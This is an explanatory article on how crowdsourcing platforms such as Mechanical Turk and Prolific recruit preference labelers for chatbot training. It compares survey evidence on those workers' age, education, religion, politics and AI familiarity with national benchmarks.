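# Demographic and political skews of crowdsourcing platforms used for preference labeling

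## How crowdsourcing platforms came to supply preference labels

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Many of those people found the work on a crowdsourcing platform, a website where businesses and researchers post small paid jobs for workers the platform has admitted. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which ran from 2005 to 2026, was the best known. Prolific and Upwork supply workers in somewhat different ways. Surveys over many years have found that the people on these sites differ from national populations in age, education, income, religion and politics. So when a developer reports that a model has learned "human preferences", those preferences may differ from the general population's.

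*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early work at the AI company Anthropic that preceded its assistant Claude. The researchers invited Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and held a quality badge from Amazon. They found that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

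### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

In Anthropic's setup, a worker typed a message to a language model, perhaps asking for advice or help with a piece of writing, and received two responses. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, then continued the conversation and chose again at each turn. Each choice is a preference label, a record that a person judged one of two or more responses to be better. Developers use collections of these labels, called preference data, to train or evaluate models. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. This approach makes use of people's frequent ability to recognize a good answer without being able to define one, but it also means that the labels depend on the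 workers' own tastes.

Nobody can label every response a model might give, so developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to the labels they have. It gives a single score to a candidate response in a conversation. An algorithm adjusts the reward model so that, in the labeled pairs, the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. After tens of thousands of pairs, it can score responses that no person has seen. The gap between two scores also predicts how often people would prefer one response to the other. Bai and colleagues found these predictions quite accurate, but limited this claim to users whom the crowdworkers represent well.

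In the last step, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people like, and heavy optimization tends to produce responses that score well but aren't good. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the labeled pairs.

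A preference label can depend on who chooses it. When Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The disagreements could reflect differences in values, care or skill, and the researchers suspected that these comparisons were a poor subsample.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it mainly with shaping style and instilling preferences that are hard to quantify, while other training stages teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems with checkable answers. AI systems also produce many of the preference comparisons. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found that most alignment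 data is now model-generated. In the most recent documents he read from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies don't say whether or how human labels enter training. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert reports that professional workforces are still generating datasets for the most popular models.

### How each recruitment route selects people

Anyone could apply for a Mechanical Turk account. According to an edition of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* from before the closure, Amazon reviewed applications, collected tax details and ran identity checks, and applicants who failed the check could not appeal. Many workers outside the United States could take their earnings only as Amazon gift cards, which presumably put some people off. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls turning to the site in 2015, when an illness meant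 she had to work from home. She says the work was marketed to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities, among others.

Workers could do only the tasks they qualified for. Requesters, Amazon's term for the people posting tasks, approved or rejected each submission and could reserve later tasks for workers with a high approval rate. They could also require the Masters Qualification, as Anthropic's team did. Workers could not apply for it. Amazon used statistical models to award it based on approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work, so the workers on any Masters-only task skew toward long-time users. Requesters could select for other characteristics with Premium Qualifications, which Amazon assigned from workers' answers to optional profile questions.

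Workers then chose tasks from a list. They might skip one because it paid badly, looked dull, or carried a warning about upsetting content, as Anthropic's did when it asked workers to provoke harmful responses. After each submission another similar task appeared, so people who liked the work could do a great deal of it. Bai and colleagues read the dialogues of the most prolific workers, kept the people whose writing showed sophistication and variety, and stayed in touch with them through a shared chat channel for the rest of the project. They had also tried the general and international workforce, but spot-checks suggested that its work was considerably worse. Any of these steps could have shifted the age and political mix of the workers, though none was intended to.

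The pool of workers who actually take tasks can be very different from the list of registered accounts. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, that figure was not recent, and Amazon did not say how many workers were still active.

Prolific is a research panel whose members confirm their identity and fill in a long profile about themselves. Researchers set eligibility rules based on those profiles, and the platform shows the study to participants who fit, who take the places first come, first served. Prolific can also fill a study to match national figures on a few traits. Researchers then approve or reject the submissions, and a participant's approval record can affect their eligibility for later studies. The panel developed around academic questionnaires,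 so it attracts people who don't mind answering them. People can also get into studies by giving false answers in their profiles.

On Upwork, a freelance marketplace, clients hire individuals. Freelancers post a profile and a rate and send proposals for advertised jobs. The client reads the proposals, sometimes tests applicants, and offers a contract. Bai and colleagues also hired workers there, after light vetting. They found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations, but Mechanical Turk workers generated data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total.

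OpenAI was far more selective when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It found about 40 labelers through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared candidates' judgments with those of its own researchers and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. The researchers also graded the replies that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. This screening favors people who already judge as the researchers do, whatever the makeup of the platform they came from.

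When a developer buys labels from a managed contractor, the contractor recruits, tests, pays and schedules the workers. In a typical purchase, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and contractor agree on detailed written instructions, the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A smaller contract costs around $500,000. Buyers may learn very little about the workers unless they ask.

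Research teams also use labeling vendors. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, for which a vendor supplied 3,603 labelers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The vendor set hourly pay between $28 and $90 according to education and country. Half of the labelers completed 26 conversations or fewer, while the busiest completed 249. The project asked labelers for their own opinions, whereas commercial buyers often give them a set of preferences to apply. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional labelers then follow the instructions or their own values.

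### Samples, benchmarks and skew

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and warns that choosing labelers narrowly or opaquely can amplify bias in models trained on the data. The comparison is useful because survey researchers have long had terms for the ways respondents are selected.

Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list that covers the population, such as a register of home addresses, so each member has a known chance of selection. This lets them calculate how far the sample's results are likely to be from the population's true values. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to join a platform and then chose the task, so nobody knows how likely a given member of the public was to end up in it. Making the sample larger does not help, because ten thousand volunteers can lean the same way as a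 hundred. All four recruitment routes yield opt-in samples. A quota sample is an opt-in sample that the researcher fills until chosen traits, such as age and sex, match the population. It will have the right number of women over 60, but those women all signed up for paid online tasks and may differ from others their age in religion or time spent online.

Researchers measure how far an opt-in sample departs from the population by comparing it with a benchmark, either a census count or a high-quality population survey. In the United States, they usually use the American Community Survey (ACS) for basic traits such as age, sex, race, education and income. The Census Bureau sends it to about 3.5 million addresses a year, and the law requires residents to answer. The ACS doesn't ask about religion or politics, so researchers often use the American National Election Studies (ANES) for those topics.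 This academic project has surveyed voting-age citizens around national elections since 1948 and asks about party, ideology, voting and churchgoing. Many people selected for the ANES decline to take part, and although its staff weight the answers to compensate, some error remains.

A skew is a difference between a group's share of the worker pool and its share of a stated population, so calling a platform "skewed" without naming the population tells readers little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a platform's workers have a university degree, compared with 35% of the country's adults and 50% of its regular chatbot users. Graduates are then overrepresented by 25 percentage points relative to adults, but by only 10 points relative to chatbot users.

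Developers have not settled on which population labelers should represent, and some had none in mind. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, through them, to OpenAI's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this "extension", since the labelers extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle. On that view, how closely labelers match the US census matters little to whether they did their job. It matters much more when a developer speaks of human values in general, as Bai and colleagues did, or wants a model to suit a whole country's public.

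### Mechanical Turk from 2005 to 2026

Mechanical Turk grew out of a system for Amazon's internal operations. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, turned it into a public marketplace, in 2005 according to IEEE Spectrum, so that other businesses could outsource tasks that people find easy and computers find hard. In 2018 Amazon tried to recast it as a source of labels for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026. In late August a banner on its home page announced that the service would close, giving no reason beyond an "assessment" of Amazon's services, and The Next Web reported the news that week. The marketplace shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to the closure notice in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). Customers of Amazon's other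 labeling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost access to its workers on the same day.

Findings about Mechanical Turk workers now describe a past workforce, but the labels those workers produced are still in circulation. Among the developers of the six model families that Chalkidis examined, only Anthropic had released any of its preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from the 2022 project. Most of that project's labels came from Mechanical Turk, so outside researchers who want to study how a major developer's labelers chose will mostly be studying Mechanical Turk workers. Some of those workers are probably still labeling elsewhere. According to a worker-organizer cited by The Next Web, many moved to competing platforms as Mechanical Turk declined. The same article names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models.

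Chalkidis found that developers described hiring and screening in detail in a few early papers, from 2022 and 2023, but disclosed very little in the documentation of later models. For academic papers, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers. The papers gave the recruitment method for 90.4% of the tasks, but the labelers' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%, and they often omitted demographic details. Even these rates may overstate how often papers report such details, because the search favored papers that gave human labeling a prominent place. For many datasets, the name of the platform is therefore the best clue to who the labelers were, and readers have to rely on surveys of the platform's workers in place of a description of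 the labelers themselves.

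## Surveys comparing Mechanical Turk workers with the US population

From 2010 to 2020, researchers repeatedly surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk and compared their answers with national benchmarks. The workers were consistently younger and more educated than American adults overall. Researchers who asked about religion and ideology also found them less religious and more liberal. How the workers differed from the population in gender, race and income, and how underrepresented Republicans were, varied with the year and with how researchers recruited.

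### Early comparisons, 2010 to 2012

Ipeirotis (2010), in *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, surveyed workers in February 2010, paying them 10 cents each. Amazon had recently begun paying Indian workers in rupees, and a recession had left many American households looking for extra money. Of the respondents, 46.8% lived in the United States, 34% lived in India, and the rest were spread over 66 other countries. Most of the Americans were women and treated the work as a side income, which Ipeirotis attributed to the number of stay-at-home parents and underemployed people among them. Most of the Indians were men, and many more of them relied on the site for a living. Among the American workers, 66.7% had incomes below $60,000, compared with 45% of US internet users.

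In *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012) restricted their survey to people in the United States. They paid 551 workers 50 cents each in February and March 2010, admitted only those with an approval rate of at least 95%, and dropped 32 people whose internet addresses were abroad. Their benchmarks were the 2008 ANES and the 2008 Current Population Survey (CPS), the federal government's main household survey on employment.

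The Mechanical Turk workers had a mean age of 32.3, compared with 46.0 in the Current Population Survey (CPS), and averaged 14.9 years of education, compared with 13.2. About 60% were women, compared with 52% in the CPS. Half had never married, twice the national share, and 42% had no religion, compared with 27% in the American National Election Studies (ANES). The share of workers who were Hispanic was about half that in the CPS, and the share who were Black was a little over a third of that in the CPS.

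On a seven-point scale from strong liberal to strong conservative, the workers averaged 3.39 and the ANES respondents 4.24. The gap in party identification was much smaller, at 3.48 against 3.70 on a similar scale. On some policies the workers were to the right of the ANES sample. 38% favored a path to citizenship for immigrants in the country illegally, compared with 49%, and 64% favored a prescription drug benefit for seniors, compared with 80%. Berinsky and colleagues suggest that the workers' youth, or the debate over health care reform that took place between the two surveys, might explain the drug benefit result. They had no ANES figure for same-sex marriage, but 31% of a separate online panel wanted a constitutional ban, about twice the share among the workers. So a pool that leans left on average won't necessarily lean left on every question a chatbot might face.

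Berinsky and colleagues concluded that the sample did not give a wildly distorted picture of the country. They were judging it as a source of participants for experiments, and it did well compared with the usual alternatives, students and local volunteers. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) makes a similar point about the choice of comparison when it reviews a 2011 study in which Mechanical Turk workers were older than the standard internet sample. A developer who wants to know what Americans prefer needs a closer match to the population than an experimenter does, because the developer is trying to measure the average answer.

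One weakness of the 2010 comparison was the gap of more than a year between the worker survey and its benchmarks. In the fall of 2012, political scientists asked 2,706 workers and 1,300 respondents to the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, a national online survey, identically worded questions at the same time. They left both samples unweighted. Younger workers resembled younger survey respondents fairly closely in party and voter registration. Older workers, who were few, were more liberal than older survey respondents, less likely to vote and less interested in the news. The two samples differed much less in occupation and location, with similar shares in each of 14 occupational sectors and about 90% of each living in urban areas.

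### The 2013 comparison with the ANES

*The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples* (Levay, Freese and Druckman, 2016) shows the size of the political and religious gaps most clearly. It compares about 2,000 workers surveyed in June 2013 with the web sample of the 2012 ANES, whose respondents also answered online. The shared format matters for subjects like churchgoing, where people may give a more respectable answer to an interviewer.

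| Characteristic | Workers, June 2013 | ANES web sample, 2012 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 31.6 years | 47.4 years | −15.8 years |
| Bachelor's degree | 45% | 29.5% | +15.5 points |
| Household income | about $54,000 | about $64,000 | about −$10,000 |
| Attends religious services | 29.4% | 54.9% | −25.5 points |
| Democrat | 46.1% | 36.1% | +10.0 points |
| Republican | 14.6% | 29.4% | −14.8 points |

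The workers were also more likely to call themselves atheist or agnostic, and they placed themselves further to the left.

Religious attendance differed more than any other percentage in the table. More than half of the ANES respondents attended services, compared with fewer than a third of the workers. Republicans were underrepresented among the workers by more than Democrats were overrepresented, because a larger share of workers than of ANES respondents belonged to neither party. The workers included roughly three Democrats for every Republican, compared with about 1.2 in the ANES sample.

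These differences matter more when a small group does most of the labeling, as in Anthropic's 2022 project. Twenty people picked at random from the 2013 worker sample would include about three Republicans on average, with roughly a 42% chance of two or fewer. Twenty people from the ANES sample would include about six on average, with about a 4% chance of two or fewer. Real projects don't pick labelers at random, so the true odds could be higher or lower.

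The traits in the table are correlated, since young Americans tend to be less religious and more Democratic than older ones. The age gap could therefore explain some of the political gap, and Levay and colleagues tested this with statistical adjustment.

### Working adults, all households and the question of income

Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (2016) compares American Mechanical Turk workers who took its survey in November 2015 with employed adults rather than all adults. Among the workers, 51% had a college degree, compared with 36% of employed adults, and 88% were under 50, compared with 66%. White people made up 77% of the workers and 65% of employed adults. The workers were almost evenly split between men and women.

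Pew also asked 2,884 of these workers how they used the site. Of those without a degree, 67% worked on it every day and 58% spent more than 10 hours a week there, compared with 59% and 40% of graduates. A quarter of all the workers earned most or all of their income from the site. This group was younger, poorer and less educated than the rest, with 32% holding degrees, compared with 58% of workers who had other substantial income.

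A group's share of workers can differ from its label share, the fraction of all labels it supplies. If graduates were 51% of the workers but worked fewer hours than the others, they probably did less than 51% of the work. A dataset built mostly by heavy users may therefore be closer to the public in education than a survey of workers suggests, but further from it in age and income.

Researchers disagree about income more than about anything else. Pew found that 74% of the workers lived in households earning $75,000 or less, compared with only 47% of employed adults. Yet Moss and Litman, in *Demographics of People on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2020), describe the income distribution as a fairly good match to the population, except at the top. They took their figures from the database of CloudResearch, a company that recruits Mechanical Turk workers for researchers. *Association between mental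 health symptoms and behavioral performance* likewise cites a survey of 2,295 workers whose household incomes mirrored national rates. (In the same survey 15% reported a disability, about half the general rate.)

Part of the conflict arises because Pew compared workers with employed adults rather than with the whole population. A household with an employed adult has at least one wage, while the general population includes retired and unemployed people, so workers look poorer by Pew's comparison. The rest depends partly on how closely one reads Moss and Litman's table. When its brackets are added up, about 58% of workers had household incomes below $60,000, compared with 47% of the population, and only 5% earned more than $150,000, compared with 15%. But workers were slightly less likely than other Americans to fall below $20,000, so they were concentrated between $20,000 and $60,000. Their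 incomes clearly differed from the population's, but the skew was milder than Pew's figures imply.

### Which differences lasted

Later studies that hired American workers to label or write data also asked about their backgrounds. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano et al., 2020) paid about 600 workers to judge whether politicians' statements were true. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero et al., 2021) repeated the exercise with 200 workers in the first days of June 2020. For *Mintaka* (Sen, Aji and Saffari, 2022), 516 workers wrote factual questions for testing AI systems, and 400 of them filled in a survey. These workers are in one way a better guide to preference labelers than Pew's respondents, because they had signed up for a labeling or writing job and not just a questionnaire. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* used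 a more conventional sample of 1,077 workers, recruited in April 2019.

| When | Source | Workers | Women | College degree | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | Berinsky and colleagues | 551 | 60% | – | 40.8% | 16.9% |
| June 2013 | Levay and colleagues | about 2,000 | – | 45% | 46.1% | 14.6% |
| November 2015 | Pew Research Center | 2,884 or more | about half | 51% | – | – |
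| April 2019 | *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* | 1,077 | 51% | – | – | – |
| Published 2020 | Roitero and colleagues | about 600 | – | 61% | 47.3% | 22.5% |
| June 2020 | Soprano and colleagues | 200 | – | at least 52% | 46% | 28% |
| 2020 | Moss and Litman | company database | 57% | – | – | – |
| Published 2022 | Sen and colleagues | 400 | 42% | 61% | – | – |

Of these traits, education shows the most consistent skew. In every sample with a usable figure, the share of graduates is well above the national share, which Sen and colleagues give as 32%. Workers also remained younger than the population, although the gap seems to have narrowed. Their mean age was about 32 in the 2010 and 2013 surveys and 37.4 in April 2019, still about ten years below the adult averages in the earlier benchmarks.

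The evidence on religion comes only from the 2010 and 2013 surveys, which agree with each other. The later samples have no comparable figures, so the 25-point difference is not a measurement of the workforce in 2022, though the religious gap may well have persisted.

Democrats stayed at about 46% or 47% from 2013 onward. The Republican share rose from 14.6% to 22.5% and then 28%, while the share who belonged to neither party fell by a similar amount. Given the sample sizes, chance alone is unlikely to explain the first increase, but it could explain the second, because a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about six points. Question wording may also have contributed, since Roitero and colleagues asked about voting preference, which may bring out a Republican lean in people who call themselves independents. On this evidence, the surplus of Democrats seems lasting, and the shortage of Republicans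 had probably shrunk by 2020.

The sex ratio shows no steady trend. Women made up a clear majority in 2010, about half in 2015 and 2019, 57% of the CloudResearch database and 42% of the people who wrote questions for Mintaka. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* describes an earlier move toward balance among American workers, which fits the first three figures but not the last two. The ratio also varies with age. Moss and Litman found that men made up only about 30% of workers aged 50 or older, so a task that attracts younger people will also attract more men. Mintaka's topics, which included sports and video games, may also have affected its ratio.

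Black Americans were a smaller share of Mechanical Turk workers than of the US population in 2010, 2019, 2020 and 2022. The Hispanic share was 6.7% in 2010, 13.1% in April 2019 and only 6% among the Mintaka writers, when the Census Bureau put the national figure at 19%. Some of this variation may come from the questionnaires, since some list Hispanic as a category alongside White and Black and others ask about it separately. Despite these differences, Moss and Litman found the workers' overall racial mix close to the population's.

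### Newcomers during the 2020 pandemic

*Turking in the time of COVID* (Arechar and Rand, 2021) compared Mechanical Turk participants from before and after nationwide social distancing began. The later participants were somewhat less likely to be white, Democratic or experienced with the platform. They also did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Most of the change came from people who joined in spring 2020, when millions of Americans lost work or were suddenly at home all day. Arechar and Rand describe these new arrivals as more diverse and representative than earlier workers, but less attentive.

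CloudResearch saw little change in the demographics it tracked over the same period, and *Mechanical Turk Demographic Trends During the Year of COVID-19* (Moss, 2021) repeats that finding for the first months. Both accounts can be right if newcomers were a small part of all active workers, since overall demographics would then barely change even though the newcomers were more often male, non-white and Republican. Newcomers could still make up a large part of the sample in a particular study that was open to them.

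Requesters decided whether new workers could take part in their tasks. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* reports two experiments, run in April and July 2020, that set no minimum number of completed tasks. Many participants had never completed a task before, and the paper blames this for poor data. The repeat experiments in February 2021 admitted only people who had completed between 500 and 5,000 tasks and were on CloudResearch's list of approved workers. Such a rule keeps out careless beginners, but in 2020 it would also have excluded many of the people who were making the pool more like the US population. Developers buying preference labels faced the same trade-off.

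### Posting time, pay and filters

Mechanical Turk tasks went to whoever took them first, so the time a task was posted affected who could take it. According to Pew Research Center, activity in 2015 was highest at 2 p.m. Eastern time, stayed near that level until 9 p.m., and was lowest between 5 and 11 a.m. A small task posted at 2 p.m. could fill before people with daytime jobs got home. Pew's figures count completed groups of tasks rather than people, and they combine American and Indian activity, so they can't show how workers' age or politics changed through the day.

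Fast recruitment also favors heavy users. If a task stays up for one day, a worker who logs in daily will see it, while a worker who logs in once a week has about a one-in-seven chance. If it stays up for two weeks, both will see it. How long a task stays up depends largely on its pay. Berinsky and colleagues offered 15 cents for a survey in January 2010 and needed 15 days to recruit 490 people. In June they offered 75 cents for a survey of similar length and recruited 400 within a day.

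There is little sign that higher pay brings in a different kind of worker. Pew varied the reward as an experiment and found only minor demographic differences between the groups. However, its survey was short and its workers were already on the site, so the experiment couldn't test whether a well-paid project lasting months would draw new people to the platform.

Experience filters probably matter more. Sen and colleagues required Mintaka's writers to have a 98% approval rate and at least 5,000 approved tasks. In 2010, most workers told Ipeirotis that they completed between 20 and 100 tasks a week, a pace at which 5,000 tasks would take one to five years. Young adults have had less time to complete that many, which helps explain why only 2% of the writers were aged 18 to 24. Anthropic's requirement of a Masters badge also favored long-time workers, so its labelers may have been older than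 the workers in the open samples of 2010 and 2013.

The title of a task can affect who takes it. Berinsky and colleagues found that their workers were more interested in politics than the respondents in either of two national surveys. This puzzled them because people came to the site to earn money. They suspected that their advertisement, which had announced a survey about public affairs, had attracted workers who were interested in politics.

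Selection continues after a worker accepts the task. Soprano and colleagues report that of the 681 people who began the June 2020 truthfulness study, only 200 finished. Another 355 gave up, including 184 who left straight after the opening questionnaire, and 126 failed the quality checks too many times. The published demographics describe only the 200 who finished. People willing to spend a long time checking political claims for two dollars may differ from those who aren't, and the same may be true of people willing to hold long conversations with a chatbot.

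### What a single survey leaves unknown

Nobody outside Amazon could draw a random sample of workers, because the company kept their contact details confidential. Researchers could only post a survey and see who answered. People who disliked questionnaires and spent their time transcribing receipts or comparing chatbot responses may be missing from these figures. As with any opt-in sample, the margin of error doesn't account for bias in who chose to respond.

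Published percentages also give little information about combinations of traits. The 2013 table gives the share of workers with degrees and the share who were Republican, but not the share of Republicans with degrees. It also doesn't show whether Republicans on the site were as religious as Republicans elsewhere. Assuming that workers resemble the rest of their group is risky, because the older workers in the 2012 comparison were unlike other older Americans.

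Changes over time are hard to establish from surveys that different teams ran once each. Between 2010 and 2022, the approval filters, questions, pay and benchmarks all changed. Moss and Litman compare the incomes of workers in 2020 with national incomes from 2018. A better design would repeat one questionnaire every year under the same recruitment rules. Arechar and Rand come closest to this, but they cover only a few months of 2020.

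All of these surveys rely on workers to describe themselves truthfully. Most are also older than the preference data that people want to interpret. Anthropic published its comparisons nine years after Levay and colleagues did their fieldwork, and by then the pandemic had changed who was coming to Mechanical Turk.

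## Surveys comparing Prolific participants with national samples

When researchers have Prolific use quotas to match a sample to national figures, this removes the most visible skew of the Mechanical Turk samples, their youth, but Prolific's American participants have still been more educated, more liberal and less religious than national samples. They have also been much more familiar with AI, a topic most of the older Mechanical Turk surveys did not cover.

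### What a "representative sample" matches

Prolific offers representative samples of the United States and the United Kingdom, at no extra charge, for studies with at least 300 participants. The standard version uses quotas to match the national population on age, sex and ethnicity. A political version does the same for age, sex and party, and a UK-only regional version does so for age, sex and region.

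To fill a standard sample, Prolific combines age, sex and ethnicity into subgroups, such as Asian women aged 25 to 34. Five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 subgroups. Prolific uses census figures to decide how many places each subgroup gets. In a study of 300 people, a subgroup that makes up 0.2% of the population would get 0.6 of a place. Prolific always includes at least one person from each subgroup, so a single participant may represent the whole subgroup.

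The categories are broad. The top age band starts at 55 and has no upper limit, so people in their late fifties and sixties can fill it. In *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) describe a study of aging that recruited from six platforms in 2021. They could not request people over 80 on Prolific, and only one of the 202 Prolific participants was that old.

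Prolific's ethnic groups follow a British scheme: White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other. There is no Hispanic group, although about 19% of Americans are Hispanic. The American political sample divides people into Democrats, Republicans and Independents using figures from 2023, so a sample recruited in 2026 matches the party balance of three years earlier. Prolific's help page lists only age, sex and party for this sample, but its sales page also lists ethnicity, so researchers who need both party and ethnicity should check that the sample covers both before they order.

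Prolific matches its samples to the general population on only three traits, which don't include education, income, religion or, in the standard version, politics. It acknowledges the problem and plans to add education and socio-economic status. It already suggests using the samples to "train your AI model to reflect the general population", but matching on three traits can't guarantee that.

### How people came to join

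Prolific's early recruitment probably explains part of its education skew. According to *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women*, the company began recruiting in 2014 through social media, flyers on university campuses and paid referrals. Since then, people have joined mainly by word of mouth. People who picked up a campus flyer were likely to have a degree or be studying for one, as were many of the friends they told.

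The same paper used a UK sample to study loneliness. Its researchers asked Prolific for 500 adults who matched the nation in age and gender, and 498 gave complete answers. Their mean age was 49, and 289 of them (58%) had at least a bachelor's degree. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, only about a third of people aged 16 or over had any higher-education qualification. The age and gender quotas did little to correct the education skew in this sample.

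Word of mouth can also change the participant pool suddenly. In July 2021 a blogger recommended Prolific as a way to earn money to an audience of mostly young women, and Cohen and colleagues note that this distorted the platform's demographics. A study open to everyone could have filled with these new participants, though quotas for age and sex would have prevented much of the change in its sample.

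### The 2024 comparison with an Ipsos sample

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of American adults who answered the same questionnaire in November and December 2024. The questions were about whether AI systems have minds, whether they deserve moral concern and how dangerous they are. One sample was 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's representative sample option. The other was 1,099 people recruited through the market research company Ipsos, with quotas for age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. Both samples were close to census figures on age and sex. The table gives other traits, before any weighting.

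| Characteristic | Prolific | Ipsos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51.4% | 38.7% | +12.7 points |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% | −9.7 points |
| Hispanic | 8% | 17.7% | about −10 points |
| Mean ideology (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 | −0.31 |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 36% | 22% | +14 points |
| Catholic | 19% | 28% | −9 points |
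| Has had a conversation with an AI or robot | 64% | 29% | +35 points |
| Works with AI | 31% | 19% | +12 points |

The Prolific sample had too many graduates and almost nobody who had left school without a diploma (0.7%, or about 11 of 1,510 people). A labeling project that recruited 300 people with the same mix would get about two such people, too few to learn much about what the least educated tenth of the Ipsos sample would prefer. But people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma made up 31% of the Prolific sample, compared with 27% of the Ipsos sample.

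Hispanic Americans were underrepresented by more than half, which is unsurprising because the quotas don't cover Hispanic ethnicity. Their underrepresentation may explain some of the shortage of Catholics, since Hispanic Americans are more likely than others to be Catholic. Protestants made up 32% of both samples.

The gap in religion may be smaller than 14 points. Pauketat and colleagues list only affiliations that more than about 5% of a sample chose, which leaves out atheists in the Ipsos sample. Including them could raise that sample's nonreligious share to as much as about 27%, leaving a gap of at least nine points. That gap would still be clear and in the same direction as those on Mechanical Turk in 2010 and 2013.

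On ideology, Prolific participants averaged slightly left of the midpoint and Ipsos respondents slightly right of it. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped heavily. As a share of the scale's length, the difference is roughly half the gap that Berinsky and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk in 2010, although the benchmarks and questions were different. Prolific participants' views also varied a little more than those of Ipsos respondents.

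Pauketat and colleagues also report much lower incomes among Prolific participants than in the national sample. They don't give the wording of the income question, and the gap is so large that one sample may have reported personal income and the other household income. It is therefore safer not to treat the gap as a skew.

### Familiarity with AI

The largest gap was in experience with AI. Nearly two-thirds of the Prolific participants had talked with an AI or robot, compared with fewer than a third of the Ipsos respondents. Almost half of the Ipsos respondents reported none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 16% on Prolific. Prolific participants were also more likely to own an AI or robotic device (43% against 29%), to have discussed AI with friends or family (59% against 34%), and to have read a book about its ethics or moral status (32% against 15%).

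Some of this gap follows from who joins a website for paid online tasks. Some may come from the tasks themselves, since researchers use Prolific to study how people interact with chatbots. Both shares have probably risen since 2024, and the gap may have narrowed.

Experience could affect which response a labeler picks. Someone who uses chatbots every day may be tired of their stock phrases, or have learned that a confident answer can be wrong, while a newcomer may be impressed by the same answer. The comparison doesn't test this, because its participants didn't label responses. It does show that a developer can match a sample to the census and still get mostly people who have used the technology before.

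That mix may be more useful than a sample of all adults to a developer who wants to please existing chatbot users. It would be a worse match for a system that people don't choose to use, such as one that answers calls at a hospital or benefits office.

### Differences in the answers

After weighting both samples to census figures, Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences on 82% of the items. The differences were therefore widespread, but many may have been small, because with samples of this size a gap of about four percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question is enough to be significant.

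One of the larger differences was on whether to ban the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings or experiences. In the Prolific sample, 57% supported a ban, compared with 66% in the Ipsos sample. Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. The Prolific average was lower on all six combined scales the researchers examined.

Prolific participants were less likely than the national sample to think sentient AI already exists (11% against 17%), but more likely to think it is possible (41% against 35%). They were also less likely to answer "not sure" to either question. Overall, the results don't divide the samples into one that is optimistic about AI and one that is worried. The demographic and AI-related traits the survey measured account for little of the gap on most scales, so a researcher couldn't easily have predicted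 these answers from the table of characteristics.

### How good a benchmark the Ipsos sample is

The Ipsos sample, which Pauketat and colleagues call nationally representative, was also opt-in. Ipsos drew it from its own iSay panel and from Dynata, Disqo and other commercial panels, whose members had signed up to take surveys. It had more quotas than the Prolific sample, including ones for education and income, but none for religion, ideology or experience with AI, which are among the traits where the two samples differed most.

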